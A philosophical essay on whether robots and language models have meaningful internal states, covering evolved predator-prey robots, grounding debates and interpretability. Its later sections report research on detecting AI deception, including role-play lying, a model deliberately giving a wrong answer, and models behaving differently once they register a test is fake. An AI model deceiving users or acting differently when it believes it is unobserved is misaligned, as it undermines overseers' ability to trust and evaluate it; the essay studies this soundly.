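Floreano and Nolfi, in *Adaptive Behavior in Competing Co-Evolving Species* (1997), evolved predators that pursued their prey. Using sensor readings from real robots, they simulated two small wheeled robots in a square arena 47 centimetres wide. Both could detect objects within about three centimetres by infrared light. The predator also had a camera with a 36-degree field of view, but the prey could move twice as fast. A contest ended when the predator touched the prey or after 500 steps, equivalent to 50 seconds on the real robots.

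Each generation had 100 predator robots and 100 prey robots, each with a simple neural network. Each robot faced the best opponents from the previous ten generations, and the best 20 of each population reproduced. The only score was how long the prey lasted, with longer times better for the prey and shorter times better for the predators.

By generation 20, the predator could follow the prey by sight, and the prey sped along the walls. By generation 70, the prey spun on the spot until it detected an approaching predator, then quickly backed away. By generation 90, the prey again raced along the walls, so fast that it couldn't avoid a predator in its path. The predator backed slowly towards a wall and waited for the prey.

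That predator was good at catching the prey of its own time, but it could hardly catch the best prey from generations 70 to 80, or even from the first ten generations. No general hunting skill improved throughout the experiment. How well a robot hunted depended on which prey it faced, as one would expect if "predator" names a relation.

The contests are good evidence for a chase, but weaker evidence of what the robots' states tracked. The predator's camera gave the position of the darkest point in view. The prey carried a black marker and the walls were white, so "prey" and "dark thing" always went together. The prey detected both the predator and the walls with the same infrared sensors. Testing whether it had a distinct response to predators would require putting a harmless object of the predator's size in the arena.

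Floreano and Nolfi also found that prey can escape without tracking the predator closely. In some runs, evolution could set how much random noise affected each connection in a robot's network. In five of the six runs, the prey ended up with more noise than the predator, and its path became hard to follow. In other runs, connections changed in response to the robot's own activity during the contest. This mainly helped the predators, which did better than the prey in most generations, whereas neither side had a clear advantage with fixed connections. A simulated rabbit could also survive by moving erratically, and its success would not be evidence that it had any state about foxes.

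The abstract of *Competitive Co-Evolutionary Robotics* makes the bolder claim that this method could develop machines "capable of setting their own goals". The experiments don't support this, because the experimenters chose time to contact as the score and kept it throughout, even though the robots' strategies changed in ways nobody had planned. A prey robot that found contact harmless and sensibly let itself be caught would have left no descendants.

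### Whether simulated prey is food

Searle remarked that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Someone could likewise object that a simulated rabbit feeds nobody, so there is no prey on the grid and the fox can't be a predator. Grim and colleagues concede something similar about their own creatures, saying that virtual agents, just because they are virtual, can't literally mean anything. This is strange, because they explain meaning by the way a community uses its signals. Their creatures make no real sound waves, but they do use signals to coordinate their behavior, and on that theory it is unclear what else they would need to mean something.

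The obvious reply to the objection is that food is always food for something, as sugar is for a bacterium. The simulated rabbit therefore only has to be food within the simulated world, not for the programmer.

But calling the rabbit food within that world doesn't make it food. When the original fox lands on the rabbit, the rabbit disappears and the fox is unchanged. An eater in the Game of Life is also unchanged after it has destroyed a glider. Adding an energy number that rises with each catch brings the fox closer to feeding, although it is doubtful whether such a number is a real need.

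A stronger case would start from the model cell of Varela, Maturana and Uribe, whose boundary is a chain of links that decay and need replacing. Suppose one such chain could break open another and use its links to repair itself. The first chain would fall apart without those links, so the second would be food for it in every respect except that neither is made of matter like ours. The objection that only chemical food counts would then rest on a definition, not on anything missing from the relation between the two chains.

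The rainstorm comparison is also misleading because the fox on the grid doesn't represent any fox in a field. A weather forecaster's simulated storm does represent a storm somewhere else, and it would be a mistake to confuse the two. The fox is a pattern in a computer's memory that physically affects another pattern there.

Using physical robots does not necessarily make the prey food either. *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, by Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada, describes a version of the contest in which both robots got their electricity through cables hung from a rotating bar. The predator gained no power from touching the prey, so the prey was no more food than the rabbit on the grid. The important feature is the predator's dependence on what it takes from the prey, which a simulation could have even if a physical robot lacks it.

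### What each position implies

The table applies the main positions, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, to the original handwritten rabbit running on an ordinary computer.

| Position | Is the chase a regularity? | Does the rabbit track the fox as a predator? | Does the fox matter to the rabbit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dennett | Yes, a real pattern | Barely, since "moves away from the fox" predicts as much | Barely, for the same reason |
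| Borrowed meaning (Searle) | Yes, but people supply the word "chase" | No, except by courtesy of the programmer | No |
| Teleosemantics | Yes | No, since selection did not shape its routine | The theory doesn't settle this |
| Self-maintenance | Yes | Not in the relevant sense, since it regulates no upkeep of its own | No |
| Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure | Yes | It has meaningful information about the fox if scrambling that information shortens its life | Yes, if deletion counts as ceasing to exist |
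| Causal structure (Albantakis) | Yes, to an observer | No | No |

Different changes to the rabbit would alter different rows of the table. If the rabbit's routine had evolved because it kept rabbits from being caught, teleosemanticists would have grounds to say that the rabbit has a state about the fox, though Millikan and Neander might disagree about whether that state represents a predator. If the rabbit also learned to tell foxes and wolves from sheep, and hid, ran or kept still as the situation required, Dennett would have much more reason to call it afraid. To satisfy the enactivists, the programmer would have to replace the deletion rule with a body that the rabbit keeps repairing and the fox can break.

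## Language models as a test of the positions

The rabbit on the grid has no words, so anyone asking what its states mean must look at its behaviour, code and history. A language model is a harder case because it produces sentences, which would mean something to readers even if nothing in the model had content of its own.

Developers train a language model to predict text. Schüle (2024) describes the process in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a number. The model converts every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its layers repeatedly adjust each vector to account for the surrounding text. It then calculates a probability for each token that could come next. If the training text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.1 after the first five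 words, training adjusts the model's connection strengths to make "mat" more likely there. To generate text, a computer picks a token using the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most chatbots also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely.

Renaming the fox "creditor" changed nothing on the grid, because the fox's routine never used the label. A language model does process words, but it receives them as numbers. If developers had numbered the tokens differently before training, the model would have learned the same patterns among different numbers. So people's understanding of the words doesn't show that the words mean anything to the model. The model seems to be in the position of Harnad's learner, who has only a Chinese dictionary. Coelho Mollo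 and Millière use the term "vector grounding problem" for the question of how a model's vectors could be about the world.

### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning:

1. A string of characters has no meaning in itself, and there are infinitely many ways to interpret it.
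2. It has a particular meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right intentions and beliefs about what the words mean.
3. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
4. So their outputs are meaningless.

They support the second premise by considering ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see it is a piece of sports equipment, so they think she has said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. If so, her intention determines what "bat" means even though her listeners would never guess it.

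A child can use words without having any thoughts about meanings or conventions, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only *implicit* beliefs and intentions. Sita's implicit beliefs about the word "bat" consist in its correspondence to two of her concepts, one for the animal and one for the equipment. Her implicit intention consists in her thought about the animal having led her to speak.

They think language models lack even these. Tokens often don't match units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to equipment. Models are trained only to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs would be about which tokens go together. When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she draws on her beliefs about New York, whereas a model calculates which tokens are likely to come next.

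The point about "bat" applies only to the vector that enters the first layer. Schüle notes that later processing makes a word's representation depend on its context, so "play" in "the children play" is represented differently from "play" in "theatrical play". The point about training doesn't settle the matter either. Selection rewarded the evolved foxes only for catches, but they still came to store the rabbit's position. *Can AI systems have free will?*, by the philosopher Christian List (2025), cites an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that beliefs about the world might help a model predict tokens, just as an accurate map helps people plan a journey. Whether a model has such beliefs is then largely an empirical question.

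List also describes a study by Gurnee and Tegmark of how language models represent places, including places in New York City. They found individual neurons that reliably encode spatial coordinates. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that a model may not use all the information that researchers can decode from it. Even so, Gurnee and Tegmark's finding casts doubt on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model has no memories about Jackson Heights to consult.

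Others reject the second premise. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who first reads about the mathematician Peano on an unreliable website, which says he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, since the proof was Gödel's. She still refers to Peano because she got his name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can refer to him in the same way, since its training text consists of words that people have used to refer to things.

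Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to Mandelkern and Linzen with Saul Kripke's condition that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to keep its reference. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, for example, is not referring to the emperor. They think Lucy meets this condition because she acquired a concept of Peano from the website, and that concept explains how she uses the name. Their reply therefore depends on the claim that nothing in a model works like a concept, which is the same empirical claim as before.

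Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill suggest that a word's meaning lies in its role in reasoning. "And" is the easiest case, because using it correctly seems to require only inferring a conjunction from two statements and each statement from the conjunction. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an AND gate follows the same pattern, and its ones and zeros could stand for lights that are on or off. This is a good objection to defining one word by itself, but it is less effective against a large network of roles in which, for example, calling something a dog supports the conclusion that it is an animal. Dennett's thermostat also became harder to reinterpret as it acquired more connections.

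Even if the argument succeeds, people can still learn from chatbots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a model's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to form a sentence. A reader can interpret the trail as if a competent speaker had written it, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning the reader supplies "ersatz meaning". They accept that a photocopy of a book has real meaning because it preserves what the author wrote, but a language model produces sentences that nobody wrote before.

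### Grounding taken over from people

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, allow that a model's sentences can convey truths about the world but deny that the model has solved the grounding problem. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. To solve the problem, a system would need its own access to the world, without relying on meanings that people have already supplied.
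2. A language model reaches the world only through text that people wrote, and people interpret what it produces.
3. Its apparent grasp of meaning therefore derives from human experience, contact with things and shared practices.
4. So it circumvents the problem by using content that people have already grounded.

They describe two ways to get from a person's situation, h, to claims about the world. The person can consult reliable writing and interpret it, which yields a set of claims P_human(h). Or the person can prompt a model and interpret its output, which yields P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound if

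P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

An ideally informed person could have drawn every claim in a sound answer from reliable writing. Any other claim is a hallucination, even if it is true. A sound answer can still be false if the human sources were wrong.

Ambiguous prompts also create a difficulty. A cricketer and someone who has found an injured animal might both ask how to look after a bat. If the model can't determine which of them is asking, its answer is certain to be sound only if every claim in it belongs to both people's sets.

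This is a useful account of when to trust a chatbot, but it doesn't show that a model's states lack content. The framework defines the last step of the model's route as the user's interpretation, so it has no place for any content that the output or the model's internal states might have without a user. The first premise also needs care, because people can think about electrons or Napoleon with no access to them except through what others have written. Floridi and colleagues can answer that people also have direct experience of other things, and their diagram includes an arrow from people to the world that has no counterpart for the model. The question is then whether some of a system's states must have direct contact with the world before any of them can be about it.

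### How training might connect a model to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière think direct contact is unnecessary. They begin by separating five things that people call grounding, which Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, sets out:

- **Referential** grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about.
- **Sensorimotor** grounding connects it to perception and action.
- **Relational** grounding connects words to other words.
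- **Communicative** grounding is the coordination of understanding between people in a conversation.
- **Epistemic** grounding connects words to stored knowledge.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the vector grounding problem concerns only referential grounding. As Rhee explains, they think such grounding requires that a model's internal states carry information about the world and that a history of selection has given those states the function of carrying it. The information can be indirect. For example, Paris affects what people do, which affects what they write, which in turn affects a model's connection strengths. They conclude that a body is not necessary for grounding, and that training a model on pictures as well as text is not sufficient, since a state could carry information from an image without having the function of doing so.

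The example of the website about Peano shows why they give RLHF a special role. If most of a model's training text repeated the website's mistake, next-word training would reward the model for completing "The incompleteness of arithmetic was proved by" with "Peano". If knowledgeable raters then preferred answers that named Gödel, the states that survived this further training would more plausibly be about the world.

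Schüle doubts that RLHF matters much here because he thinks it mainly controls a model's output without significantly changing its internal representations. He also points out that earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it. But on a theory that bases content on history, a state can acquire a new meaning without changing internally, as the coin detector's state did in Panama. Schüle's point would count against the theory only if the states' accuracy about the world played no part in why further training kept them.

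Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a model with grounded states understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions what such grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding would give a model's states meaning in the weaker sense of having content that doesn't depend on a reader.

Rhee thinks "hooking onto" an object is too simple a picture of reference. We judge whether people are referring to Paris by how they use the name, distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and carry on the conversation. Rhee calls this whole pattern of descriptions, memories, distinctions and uses a referential profile. People build their profiles partly through perception and memory. On Rhee's account, a model acquires a more limited kind of profile by turning relations in human language into numerical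 relations. These are spread across its vectors, and the context of a conversation reactivates them.

This helps with another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objections. They argue that because millions of people are called Muhammad, a model with one vector for the name would either refer to nobody in particular or always refer to the most famous Muhammad. If the rest of the conversation determines which profile becomes active, the model could distinguish one Muhammad from another much as people do.

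Rhee calls this kind of reference derivative, but it may not depend on readers as the meaning of ink on a page does. A model's states could get their content from past human writing and still have that content when nobody is reading, just as a student's thoughts about electrons keep the content they got from teachers.

Content could also belong to the words rather than to the model. Freire and colleagues discuss Jumbly Grindrod's application of Millikan's theory. On this theory, words have their own functions and can be about things when a speaker's use of them relies on a suitable mapping to the world. Freire and colleagues point out that a model could use words this way without intending to, so the theory would not show that the model has a mind.

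### Role-play and the missing motive

A model's states might have content without being beliefs or goals. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss how to test a detector of strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Such a test requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, so they need to know when a model has beliefs and goals.

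Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's account of belief. Beliefs, desires and actions form a triangle, so someone who knows two of them can often work out the third. With an animal, an observer can usually take the desire for granted. If a hungry dog ignores food, it probably doesn't know the food is there.

Even with animals, it can be hard to tell deception from habit. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet and then play in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining in the same way at an owner who is obviously sceptical, habit is more likely.

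Nobody can take a language model's desires for granted. Training selected the model for reducing loss, but that may reveal as little about what the model wants as evolution's selection for having many descendants reveals about what a dog wants. It can also be hard to identify a model's beliefs. If a person says that a bridge is safe but refuses to cross it, the refusal gives us a reason to doubt what they said. A model that only converses has no actions apart from its words, so if it produces two contradictory sentences, it may be unclear which of them, if either, expresses a belief. A model that edits files or uses other software can act in ways that conflict with what it writes, so Smith and colleagues suggest studying such models.

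Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. In one test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents beneath the White House and knows about a security incident. The President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and added descriptions of the agent's straight back and hidden adrenaline. The benchmark that includes this test would label the answer dishonest. But an author who writes a lying character isn't lying, and Smith and colleagues think the model was treating the prompt as an exercise in writing fiction. When the researchers told models to feel free to stop role-playing, the models almost always went back to identifying themselves correctly.

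In a different prompt, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop this identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the plain statement may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

A prompt meant to test a model's beliefs may change those beliefs or lead the model to play a role. An experimenter who hides a dog's food also changes what the dog believes, but the dog won't take this as a request to play a role. Some interpretations of a model's behaviour are still better than others. In another test, the user said that a correct answer would help to make a biological weapon and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the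 user's plan. Smith and colleagues point out that a model set on deceiving the user would be unlikely to announce it. They think a conflict between refusing and following the instruction explains the behaviour better.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues have proposed treating all of a chatbot's dialogue as role-play, to avoid ascribing human properties that it lacks. This is a sensible warning against taking a sentence such as "I feel sad" at face value. But if "role-play" is meant literally, it can't replace all talk of mental states, because pretending ordinarily requires believing something other than what one pretends. If a model has no beliefs, calling its dialogue role-play is just another description from the intentional stance.

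### Whether a useful description is evidence of an agent

List thinks that the usefulness of the intentional stance can be evidence of real agency:

1. If a theory explains something well, and especially if we can't explain it properly without the theory, we have evidence that what the theory describes is real. This is why physicists believe in gravity.
2. We may be unable to explain the behaviour of some AI systems properly without treating them as agents with beliefs and goals.
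3. If so, we have evidence that those systems really are agents.

List treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett treats it as what agency consists in. List's version has the advantage that it can accommodate Block's lookup table, because the table's replies would be misleading evidence of agency. But List then needs to say what agency does consist in. He defines beliefs as representations of how things are, so he still needs an account of what makes a state represent one thing and not another.

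The second premise also requires a comparison with other explanations. Treating Gemini as a secret service agent who wants to hide a security breach predicts its answer to the President. Treating it as writing a story predicts that answer as well as the descriptions of the character's posture and how easily the role-play ends. So if List's argument supports belief in any agent here, it supports belief in one that is writing a story.

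Freire and colleagues are more cautious about the intentional stance. They treat it as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what a system is really like, and they stress how readily people see minds in things. People who watch an animation of moving triangles and circles describe a chase, and users of the simple 1960s chatbot ELIZA credited it with empathy. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud.

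This tendency explains why a user might ascribe beliefs to a model that has none, but not why predictions based on those beliefs sometimes come true. A programmer might work out that a model is confused about which software a project uses, correct this in the prompt and get working code. That success depends on the model as well as the programmer. Dennett would say that the programmer has found a real pattern.

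Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, goes further and places meaning entirely on the human side of the conversation. Only people judge whether an answer is correct and are accountable for it, and it counts as a reason or as evidence only if they accept it as such. Asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can challenge. Fenoglio treats this as a position in a social practice, so no evidence about a model's behaviour or abilities could show that the model holds such a position.

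That is a plausible account of responsibility, but it sets too high a standard for belief. People reasonably say that a dog believes there is food in the cupboard, even though nobody asks the dog to justify its commitments. A model could likewise have belief-like states even if only people were answerable for what it wrote.

### Changing a model's internal state

List's account suggests a way to go beyond comparing descriptions. He says that a mental state causes an action if the agent wouldn't have taken the action without that state, and would still have taken it with that state in similar circumstances. Researchers can test this in a language model by altering an internal state and keeping the rest the same.

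Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They looked for internal states that make a model ready to use a particular word, whether or not it goes on to do so. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the model's vector in layer ℓ at position t, and h_final,t′ is its vector in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the earlier vector affects the later one. E averages over positions and over 1,000 texts, which removes effects specific to one context. Since the last layer's vector determines the probabilities of the next token, the researchers could find a direction in each layer that generally makes a given word more likely, either immediately or later on. The J-space is their name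 for the set of states they can build by combining a few of these directions at a time.

In one example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It output only the count, but the directions for "halfway" and "done" became active, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the output.

When the researchers suppressed the whole J-space, the model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the model can use the same state for several purposes. For example, once the state for "France" is active, the model can use it to name the country's capital, currency or continent.

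Other interventions changed the model's behaviour. In some safety tests, states for words such as "fake" and "fictional" became active, and removing them could make the model behave harmfully when it had not before. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. States for "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" were now active in those situations, and removing them largely reversed the improvement.

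This is better evidence than finding that information is present in a model, because it shows that the states affect what the model does. But the method is approximate and mostly covers concepts that a single token can express. Removing a state might also disrupt processing that has little to do with the word researchers use to label it. Much of the work concerns the company's own models, but the researchers have also released results for open models, so others can examine how the method performs on those.

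The results are awkward for Hattiangadi and Schoubye. On their account, an implicit intention is an internal representation that explains what a speaker says, and the state for "France" seems to play that role in several different answers. They can object that the state represents the word rather than the country, since the researchers identified it by its tendency to produce the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the state is about the country if training preserved it because it helped the model get facts about France right. The interventions can't show why training preserved the state, because they test only what it does now.

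Dennett and List get more direct support. If a model behaves well because it registers that a test is fake, someone taking the intentional stance would expect its behaviour to change when researchers remove that state. The method might even help with role-play, since the researchers found that a trained Claude model flags its responses as fictional when it plays a different character. If Smith and colleagues' interpretation is right, the same signal should appear in a model that answers the President, but not in one that has accepted that it is Qwen. To interpret such a result, researchers would still need some cases in which they already knew whether the model was pretending.

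Searle could accept all these findings, since they describe a program in more detail. Defenders of integrated information theory would also be unmoved, because they look for feedback in the hardware, and the researchers found that a model passes on the contents of the J-space within a single forward pass. Enactivists would ask what the model stands to lose. The researchers saw a state for "panic" during safety tests, but the file that stores a model's connection strengths stays intact however badly the model answers. Its developers might withdraw a model that did badly, but that is more like the rule that deletes the rabbit than like starvation.
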